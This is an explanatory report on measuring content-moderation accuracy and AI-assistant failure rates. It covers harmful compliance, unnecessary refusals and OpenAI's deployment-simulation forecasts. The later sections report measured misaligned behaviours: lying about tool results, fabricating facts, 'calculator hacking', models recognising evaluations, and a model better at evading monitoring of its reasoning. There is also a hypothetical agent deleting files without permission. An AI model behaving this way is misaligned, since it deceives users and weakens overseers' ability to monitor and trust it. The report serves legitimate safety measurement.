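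When people complained to Facebook about its decision to keep ordinary content they had reported, Facebook removed the content in about 10% of cases. The centre's 63% is much higher, but it covers several platforms and a much smaller, more determined group of users. The gap could come from differences in the cases, from Facebook's reluctance to reverse itself, or from both. Giving the centre a random sample of Facebook's rejected complaints would separate the two explanations.

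### Why platforms' accuracy figures are hard to compare

Large platforms must publish the accuracy of their automated moderation twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. At first they chose their own measures. Meta used its automation overturn rate, while TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 without defining the term.

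A common template for DSA transparency reports took effect in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using it in early 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The template also requires accuracy, precision and recall for automated systems, so Meta now reports recall in the EU, but not in its worldwide enforcement report.

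*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures for eight platforms. The first three columns below show what the platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
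| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

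The calculation works because accuracy, precision and recall all come from the same four outcomes. Let v be the share of items that broke the rules, and A, P and R the accuracy, precision and recall. Missed violations are v × (1 − R) of all items, and wrongful removals are v × R × (1 − P) / P. Together they make up all the errors, 1 − A, so

v = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R × (1 − P) / P)

The answer is approximate because some platforms rounded their figures, and it assumes that each platform calculated all three rates from the same set of items. Snapchat cannot have done so, because its precision and recall mean that at most 11% of decisions could be wrong, while its accuracy implies that 16% were. It may have averaged results from different systems or samples.

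The implied share of items that broke the rules is about 1% for YouTube and about 96% for TikTok, which suggests that the platforms tested their systems on very different material. YouTube's accuracy was 98.9% and TikTok's was 91.8%, but this doesn't show that YouTube's system was better, because YouTube could have scored about the same by removing nothing.

TikTok's recall may leave out violations that nobody found, which recall would normally include. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, which exactly matches the recall in the table. If "all violating content" means everything TikTok found, its recall is the share of known violations that software handled. This would also explain why nearly all the items in its calculation broke the rules. Facebook's 52% appears to come from a much broader set of content,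 so it could reflect a more thorough test despite being lower. Trujillo and colleagues do not report how either company counted the violations it missed.

The same doubt applies to precision. TikTok described 97.6% of its automated decisions as "confirmed as correct", but it is unclear from this phrase who confirmed them. The platform in the worked example would report 97% precision instead of 90% if it counted every removal it did not later reverse as correct. Meta put Instagram's EU precision at 97% for the second half of 2025, while relabelling gave a worldwide figure of just over 87% for the third quarter. Automated decisions in the EU may be more accurate than enforcement as a whole. But if Meta based the EU figure on restored items, as it had with the automation overturn rate, it counted mistakes that nobody appealed as correct.

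A platform's figures can also be hard to compare from one report to the next. TikTok's reported accuracy fell from 99.2% to 91.8% in six months, which would be a tenfold rise in its error rate if both figures measured the same thing. Over the same period, its reported removals rose fourfold, from 27.8 million to 112 million (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*), which suggests that TikTok changed what it counts.

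Breakdowns by language have similar gaps. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. A figure for Belgium, which has three official languages, cannot show whether the software works worse in Dutch than in French.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Platforms must also record each decision in a public EU database, so the totals there should match those in their reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own rules. Facebook's totals were close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. YouTube reported 30 million decisions on user content but recorded 170,000 in the database, and X reported 21 million but recorded none. The denominator of YouTube's error rate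 would be about 176 times larger if it came from the report instead of the database.

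## Defining the same measurements for an AI assistant

Accuracy figures in the EU's platform reports are hard to compare because companies tested their systems on different sets of items. An AI company measuring its assistant must similarly decide which conversations to include, what to count, and which version of which policy defines a mistake. It can then estimate how often the assistant helps when it should refuse (harmful compliance) and how often it refuses when it should help (unnecessary refusal).

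### Which conversations to include

A company may offer the same model through a chat app, a coding tool and an interface that other businesses build on. People ask for different things in each, so failure rates can differ widely. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, described an extreme case in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. One customer had built a role-playing game on OpenAI's models, and an analysis found that over 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". If the game had accounted for 0.1% of all conversations, it would have added only about 0.03 percentage points to a company-wide rate.

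Privacy settings also limit what a company can sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, in which the company replays past conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. OpenAI removed identifying information from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and analysed them, using only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models.

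People who opt out may ask about different things than other users do. Suppose 30% of responses go to users who opted out, and 20 per 100,000 of those responses are harmful, compared with 10 per 100,000 for everyone else. The true rate is then 13 per 100,000, but the company would measure 10. A larger sample would not help, because it would still exclude the conversations of users who opted out.

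Anyone can run an open model on their own computer, where its developer cannot see the conversations and so cannot measure them. In *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that companies hosting open models should report on them instead.

### Responses, conversations, users and actions

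The same events produce different rates depending on what the company counts. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. These figures describe users' distress, but the choice of unit affects the assistant's failure rates in the same way.

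Suppose someone asks for malware five times, rewording the request each time. The assistant refuses four times and then writes the malware. It failed in 20% of its responses, but the user got what they wanted, so the conversation as a whole was a failure.

In its deployment simulations, OpenAI evaluates single responses and gives rates per 100,000. The single response is a practical main unit because each one is a separate decision to help or refuse. The labeller still needs to read the earlier messages because, as OpenAI has acknowledged, signs of risk can be spread across a conversation, so a reply that looks harmless alone may be a mistake in context. OpenAI also says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A separate rate for long conversations would show the size of any decline.

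A single response is often too small a unit for measuring an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks using software tools, because one task can involve hundreds of actions. If an agent takes 200 actions in one task and one of them deletes files without permission, the failure rate is 0.5% of actions but 100% of tasks. The agent may not mention the deletion in its final message to the user, so labellers need the log of the whole task.

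### The policy that defines a mistake

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. They also have usage policies, which cover what users may do. A user who asks for malware may break the usage policy even if the assistant refuses, so the number of usage violations differs from the number of assistant failures. To measure failures, a company needs a standard for the assistant's responses.

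The measurement also needs to record the date of the standard used to judge answers. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). An answer that was correct in September could count as harmful compliance under the new rule. OpenAI planned to introduce the changes over several weeks, so labellers would also need to know which rules applied to each conversation.

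The correct response can also depend on the account. Under the same changes, ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers even if they show no violent intent. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the assistant more cautious about topics such as graphic violence. ChatGPT may also be more careful with seemingly innocent questions when recent conversations contain signs of possible violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

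Age prediction complicates this further. OpenAI uses signals such as behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18, and it sometimes mistakenly gives adults the teen version. ChatGPT may then refuse an adult's question because it is correctly following the rules for a teen account. The company could judge responses by the account's settings and measure age-prediction errors separately. Otherwise, a change in the age-prediction system could be mistaken for a change in the model.

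### Harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal

Harmful compliance includes giving only part of what the policy prohibits, and unnecessary refusal includes withholding only part of what it says to provide.

But a partial answer can also be correct. OpenAI says it sometimes wants ChatGPT to give a partial or high-level answer, because more detail could be unsafe. Labellers therefore have to decide how much help the policy calls for before they judge the assistant's answer.

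| Policy calls for | Full help | Partial help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full help** | Correct | Unnecessary refusal (partial) | Unnecessary refusal |
| **Partial help** | Harmful compliance | Correct, if it gives the right part | Unnecessary refusal |
| **Refusal** | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance (partial) | Correct |

Some responses contain both mistakes. Suppose someone asks how to recognise a phishing email and also wants one to send to a stranger. If the assistant writes the email but leaves out the advice, it provides the prohibited part and withholds the permitted part. Labellers can record both mistakes by judging separately whether the response included anything the policy prohibits and whether it withheld anything the policy says to provide.

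The company should report partial failures separately instead of giving each one half a point. Otherwise, 100 partial refusals count the same as 50 complete ones, although the users may have had very different experiences.

The two questions also catch cases where the request deserved help but the response included harmful material that nobody requested. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lensa, an app that turned selfies into avatars and produced nude images of women who had not asked for them. Adler recalls that the AI sometimes started the sexual content in the role-playing game.

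### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gives 10 million responses a day. It should refuse 0.2% of requests, but it answers 5% of those. It also refuses 0.3% of the other requests. For simplicity, suppose also that every response is either full help or a complete refusal, and that harmful material appears only when users request it.

| | Should refuse | Should help | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
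| **Refused** | 19,000 | 29,940 | 48,940 |
| **Helped** | 1,000 | 9,950,060 | 9,951,060 |
| **Total** | 20,000 | 9,980,000 | 10,000,000 |

Each failure has a rate per response and a rate among the requests where it could occur:

| | Share of all responses | Share of requests where it could occur |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful compliance | 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 10 per 100,000 | 1,000 / 20,000 = 5% |
| Unnecessary refusal | 29,940 / 10,000,000 = about 299 per 100,000 | 29,940 / 9,980,000 = 0.3% |

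The two rates of harmful compliance differ by a factor of 500. The rate of 10 per 100,000 measures how common harmful answers are in everyday use, while the 5% measures how often the assistant complies with requests it should refuse. The two rates of unnecessary refusal are almost the same because nearly all requests deserve help.

Of the 48,940 refusals, 29,940 (61%) were unnecessary. Most refusals were mistakes even though the assistant wrongly refused only 3 in 1,000 permitted requests, because permitted requests outnumbered prohibited ones 499 to 1.

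Overall accuracy is misleading here too. The assistant is right 99.7% of the time, but it would be right 99.8% of the time if it never refused anything, even though all 20,000 of its mistakes would then be harmful answers.

Published results often use the narrower denominator. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that an updated model followed OpenAI's rules on 92% of test prompts about psychosis, up from 27%. If the model also failed on 8% of real messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and those made up 0.01% of all messages, the failure rate across all messages would be about 0.8 per 100,000. But the 8% comes from test prompts, which may be harder than typical messages, so the real rate could be quite different.

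### When users' requests change

These figures can change even if the model stays the same. Let q be the share of requests that call for refusal, c the share of those that the assistant answers, and u the share of other requests that it refuses. Then

harmful compliance, as a share of all responses = q × c

unnecessary refusal, as a share of all responses = (1 − q) × u

unnecessary share of refusals = (1 − q) × u / ((1 − q) × u + q × (1 − c))

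The next table keeps c at 5% and u at 0.3%, and changes only what users ask for.

| Requests that call for refusal | Harmful compliance per 100,000 | Unnecessary refusal per 100,000 | Unnecessary share of refusals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 5 | 300 | 76% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 299 | 61% |
| 0.4% | 20 | 299 | 44% |

If people make twice as many requests that the assistant should refuse, harmful compliance doubles. The refusals also appear to become more accurate, because a larger share of them are justified. A new jailbreak that spreads online, or a wave of account bans, could change the number of these requests.

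The narrower rates can also change, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose 2% of permitted requests concern sensitive subjects such as drug doses, and the assistant refuses 10% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Overall, it refuses about 0.3% of permitted requests. If the sensitive share rises to 4%, that rises to about 0.5%, although the assistant treats each kind of request as before.

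A company can separate these effects by calculating a rate for each type of request, then weighting those rates by the same mix of types in both periods. It can also replay the same conversations with the old and new models, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. OpenAI cautions that past conversations may not match how people use a new model, particularly after a product change or a major world event. A company needs both the unadjusted rate, which shows what users received, and the adjusted rate, which shows whether the model changed.

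### A sampling plan

In a random sample of 32,000 of the day's responses, labellers would find about 96 unnecessary refusals but only 3 harmful answers. The company can get better estimates from a stratified sample, like those that platforms use to measure prevalence.

Suppose its software recognises every refusal. It also flags 50,000 of the other responses as risky, and these include 800 of the 1,000 harmful answers. The company could divide the same 32,000 labels like this:

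| Group | Responses a day | Harmful answers | Unnecessary refusals | Labels a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusals | 48,940 | 0 | 29,940 | 2,000 |
| Flagged as risky | 50,000 | 800 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Everything else | 9,901,060 | 200 | 0 | 20,000 |

Sampling the refusals separately greatly reduces the number of labels needed. The company already knows how many refusals there were, so labellers only have to estimate the share that were unnecessary. With 2,000 labels, the estimate is 299 per 100,000, plus or minus about 10. A simple random sample would need about a million labels to be as precise.

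Harmful compliance is harder to measure. The flagged group alone gives an estimate of 8 per 100,000, plus or minus about 1.2, but this leaves out the harmful answers that the software missed. The third group, the random base sample, covers those. On about two days in three, its 20,000 daily labels will contain no harmful answers, so the company needs to combine many days. After 30 days, it could estimate harmful compliance at 10 per 100,000, plus or minus about 1.1. A simple random sample with the same 960,000 labels would have a margin of about 2.0.

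The base sample also reveals refusals that the software misses. An assistant can leave out part of an answer without saying so, and software that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will not detect the omission.

Labellers can first read the conversation up to the user's latest request, without the response, and decide how much help the policy calls for. They then read the response and judge how much help the assistant gave. If they saw both together, a polite, confident refusal might lead them to think the request was dangerous. The company can also reuse the labels on requests when it replays the conversations with another model.

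Two people should label each item independently, without knowing which group it came from or which model wrote the response. Someone who knows that software flagged a response may expect to find a problem in it.

Specialists should check every answer labelled harmful in the base sample, because one harmless answer labelled harmful by mistake would add about 5 per 100,000 to that day's estimate, which is half the true rate.

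The plan also provides the narrower rates without labelling every request. The estimated 1,000 harmful answers and 19,000 justified refusals add up to 20,000 requests that called for refusal, so the assistant answered an estimated 5% of the requests it should have refused.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies could automate much of this work. Software can pick out conversations about medicine or law, for example, but they would want an expert to decide whether the advice was wrong. Automation also means fewer people have to read private conversations. As on platforms, the labelling model (the grader) should be separate from the model it checks.

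### How far the comparison with platforms holds

Measuring an assistant has a lot in common with measuring a platform. Violations are rare, reliable labels are expensive, and reducing one type of mistake tends to increase the other. An assistant that becomes more cautious will usually give fewer harmful answers and refuse more permitted requests. Most platform metrics therefore have a counterpart:

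| Platform metric | Counterpart for an assistant | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Prevalence | Harmful compliance as a share of all responses | 10 per 100,000 |
| Recall | Share of requests calling for refusal that it refuses | 95% |
| Enforcement precision | Share of refusals that are justified | 39% |
| False positive rate | Share of permitted requests that it refuses | 0.3% |
| False positive volume | Number of unnecessary refusals | 29,940 a day |
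| Content actioned | Number of refusals, ended chats or suspended accounts | 48,940 refusals a day |
| Proactive rate | No close counterpart | – |
| Reversal rate | Successful appeals against account suspensions | – |

A platform can blame a rise in prevalence on what its users post, but an AI company's own model writes the assistant's responses, even though users affect the failure rate through what they ask. This also makes some measurements easier, because the company can give a new model the same request an earlier model received, or ask the same model several times to see how often it refuses. A platform cannot find out what its users would have posted under a different system.

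A response also usually has only one reader, so counting responses is the same as counting views, and the company does not need to weight the sample by audience. But the number of readers is an even poorer guide to harm than it is on a platform, because one person who gets working instructions for a weapon could injure many others.

Harmful answers are also harder to discover because only one person reads them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers can see many social media posts but cannot see private chats. Someone who asked for prohibited help and received it has little reason to report the answer.

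The user's intent is often hidden. The same question about lethal drug doses could come from a nurse or from someone who plans to poison a relative. Labellers see only what the user wrote, so they cannot always tell which response was right. They can judge whether the response was reasonable given the conversation, but not whether it went to someone who meant harm.

Rules that ignore intent are easier to apply because labellers do not have to guess why someone asked. OpenAI wrote that its new limits on details of mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". But if ChatGPT refuses a historian who has a good reason to want those details, the refusal is correct under the policy, so it does not count as unnecessary. A company can therefore reduce its measured rate of unnecessary refusal by writing stricter rules. To find out whether a rule is too strict, it would have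 to ask users or outside experts, because samples labelled under that rule cannot show this.

Finally, a platform usually removes a post after people have seen it, but a refusal stops the harmful answer before anyone reads it, so there is no removed item to count. The closest equivalents are actions against conversations and accounts. ChatGPT will be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. The company also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Counts of these actions, like removal counts, do not show whether safety has improved.

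### Proposals for public reporting

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that AI companies explain how they define and detect each category of harmful output, report how often users encountered it, and analyse how well filters and enforcement work. Their proposal includes harmful material that nobody requested and users' reliance on wrong medical, legal or financial advice. A measure of harmful compliance could miss both problems, and how much of them it covers depends on whether the company's policy prohibits them.

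Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to likely objections from companies. Reviewing every conversation would cost too much, but they argue that estimating frequencies takes only a small sample, and that AI companies already employ people to label responses for training. They concede that experts and wider language coverage would raise costs. Rare failures can also require a large sample, such as the 960,000 labels in the sampling plan. To the objection that the reports could bring bad publicity, they reply that the reports are meant to reveal how well companies are doing.

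In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a standard report with 100 indicators. They distinguish the usage violations a company detects from the total, which includes those it misses, and recommend estimating the total by random sampling. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) adds that developers could borrow platforms' procedures for telling users about account restrictions and handling appeals.

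Bommasani and colleagues also discuss the problems with platforms' reports. Companies chose their own metrics and methods, so readers could not compare the reports, and critics saw them as marketing. The reports were expensive to produce, and outsiders rarely had enough access to verify the numbers. Bommasani and colleagues propose that someone other than the companies choose the indicators, and that every developer be required to report the same ones and explain its methods. This would help readers compare reports more than verify them, because a company could still report a wrong number in the standard format.

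OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave figures on mental health, had some of the same problems. It said the company had reduced responses that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65–80%. Adler objected that it gave no historical figures for how many users showed signs of distress, and called for regular reports, perhaps quarterly. In a commentary for Georgetown Law (2025), the former US officials Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine criticised OpenAI for not explaining its standards or methods in enough detail. They also noted OpenAI's warning that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". Relabelling old samples, as Pinterest does, would solve much of this comparability problem.

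Others want governments to require reporting. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, recommends that companies report standard figures on high-risk events to state authorities, including how often their systems detect a user in crisis, the false positives and false negatives, and how long they take to hand the user over to human help. To count the false negatives, a company would have to label some conversations that its system did not flag. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) says one lesson from social media is that voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective at addressing harms.

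Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that chatbots and social media are "vastly different" and that lawmakers should not copy rules from one to the other. She mainly criticizes measures such as age verification and content restrictions, and she recommends transparency. Sampled error rates are compatible with her position if the definitions suit an assistant.

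OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples. If the data consist of referrals and paused accounts, readers will learn how often OpenAI acted but not how often ChatGPT gave dangerous help or refused harmless questions. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Individual examples like these can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, but estimating how common those failures are requires a sample of ordinary conversations.

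## Measuring harmful compliance in real use

OpenAI has labelled large samples of ordinary ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often ChatGPT gives disallowed answers. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports rates for four GPT-5 series releases and tests whether deployment simulation could have forecast them. For GPT-5.4, the most recent of the four, the rates for 11 kinds of disallowed content add up to about 0.3% of responses.

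### How the simulation works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of these responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions of the grader for each one.
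5. Use the share of simulated responses that each grader flags as the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on a sample of the new model's real responses.

The study's 1.3 million conversations took place between August 2025 and March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders were also GPT-5 Thinking models, from the same family as the models they checked.

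Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as sexual material or help with violent crime, and correspond to harmful compliance. The other nine mostly cover misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned.

OpenAI's sample excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, traffic from other companies' products, and users who opted out of sharing their data. People may use temporary chats for requests they don't want on record, so the excluded conversations could have a different failure rate.

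The same graders label simulated and real responses, so their mistakes appear in both. A close match therefore shows that the simulation reproduced what the graders would find in real traffic, but not that the graders were right. Williams and colleagues describe the graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and they do not correct the rates for mislabelling.

### How often ChatGPT gave prohibited answers

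The table shows the number of flagged responses per 100,000.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
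| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

If no response fell into more than one category, graders flagged 312 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and 242 from GPT-5.2. The rate was higher for GPT-5.4 in eight of the 11 categories. GPT-5.4 may have been more permissive, but people may also have asked it for different things, since the two samples come from different months. In the earlier deployments, rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. OpenAI sometimes changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation.

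The lowest rates are the least certain. GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm corresponds to about 26 responses in a sample of 700,000, so sampling error alone gives a range from 2.3 to 5.1 per 100,000. Labelling errors could matter more. If the grader wrongly flagged one permitted response in 50,000, those mistakes would account for more than half of the measured rate.

These rates are shares of all responses. Williams and colleagues do not estimate how many requests ChatGPT should have refused, so their study cannot show how often ChatGPT complied with requests for prohibited material.

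The rates in real use differ widely from the test results in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the Challenging Prompts test, OpenAI selects real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 6.7% of the test prompts about sexual content, about 60 times the rate in ordinary use. Its failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing was 0.0% in the test, but graders flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 real responses for it. The model's failure rate on the test prompts was three times as high for harassment as for sexual content, but sexual content was the more common failure in real use.

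### How the forecasts compared with what happened

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI compared the simulation's predictions with those from Challenging Prompts for nine categories of disallowed content at three launches, a total of 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

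Part of the simulation's advantage over the test prompts comes from extremism. All four models scored 0.0% on the test prompts about extremism, so the prompts predicted no change at each launch and were wrong three times. The simulation was right three times, but on very little evidence. At the first launch, for example, its estimate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of roughly one response versus two in samples of about 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the test prompts in seven.

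The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are common and others rare whichever model is in use, so even forecasting no change from the previous model would give a strong correlation. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.4's measured rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with the rates already measured for GPT-5.2.

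The study's main test was whether the simulation could beat this assumption that rates would stay as they were. OpenAI registered the test publicly before looking at GPT-5.4's production data. It scored each forecast with

loss = −(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

where N is the number of sampled responses, K is the number that the grader flagged, and p is the forecast rate. A lower loss means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). To calculate this p-value, the researchers reversed the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination. About two thirds of the combinations were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real result.

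Three misaligned actions account for most of the difference in total loss. A positive number in the last column means the simulation did worse than assuming no change.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Difference in loss (× 10,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +9.96 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −9.74 |
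| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +5.70 |
| The other 17 combined | – | – | – | +0.54 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, but it badly underestimated the other two behaviours. Frequent behaviours affect this score most, so the simulation would have scored better than the other method if fabricated facts had been left out. On the 11 categories of disallowed content, the two methods scored almost the same. The simulation was more accurate in seven of them, but its underestimates for harassment and emotional reliance cancelled out that advantage.

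Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to many rates changing little between the two models. The simulation came closer than a prediction of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Selecting the categories whose rates did change also puts the no-change prediction at a disadvantage.

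OpenAI finished the tested forecasts after GPT-5.4's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. The researchers later found that they had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption that rates would not change look worse. Correcting the figure raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

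A second registered test compared the simulation with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The simulation did better (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation. The original pre-release forecasts gave p-values of 0.64 and 0.13 for the two tests.

### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

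In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The measured rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times the forecast, the largest error in the study. The researchers acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after its release. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

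The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the responses with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to handle because a web search may return different pages a month later, and an agent's tool calls may read or change files. If the company let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

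OpenAI's solution is to have another model imitate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees used Codex, its coding agent. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only versions of network services. A judging model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the imitator had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

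The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody had thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later found it by auditing a simulation of that release. One fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of what else an audit would catch. An audit of GPT-5.4's real responses found nothing new. The researchers calculate that it would have caught any new misalignment occurring more than about 3 times per 100,000 responses, assuming the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

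### Why models recognise tests more easily than replayed conversations

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which would make the results too optimistic. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The model classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each of six groups of ordinary tests.

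GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it identified tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to put the answer in a file called `solution.py`. A replayed conversation usually lacks these clues because it contains a real request and its real history. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

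Models also mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. In evaluations designed to reveal scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims), GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an evaluation 26.8% of the time. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

The simulation may have predicted changes better than Challenging Prompts did because of how OpenAI chose those prompts. A set of requests on which older models failed is useful for checking whether those failures persist, but it is little help in estimating how often people make such requests or predicting where a new model will fail. Recognition probably does not explain the difference. The prompts also come from real conversations, and OpenAI did not include them in this experiment.

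Later models may be harder to measure. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. This matters most for measuring misaligned actions, because the graders for those actions read the model's private reasoning to decide, for example, whether it knew that a claim was false. The graders for disallowed content do not depend on the reasoning in the same way, so the rates of harmful compliance are less affected.

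### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since applied the method to the coding agents its staff use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed employees' Codex sessions with the new model and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. To check the simulation, it also replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4 and got misalignment rates close to those in the real sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour in the same way.

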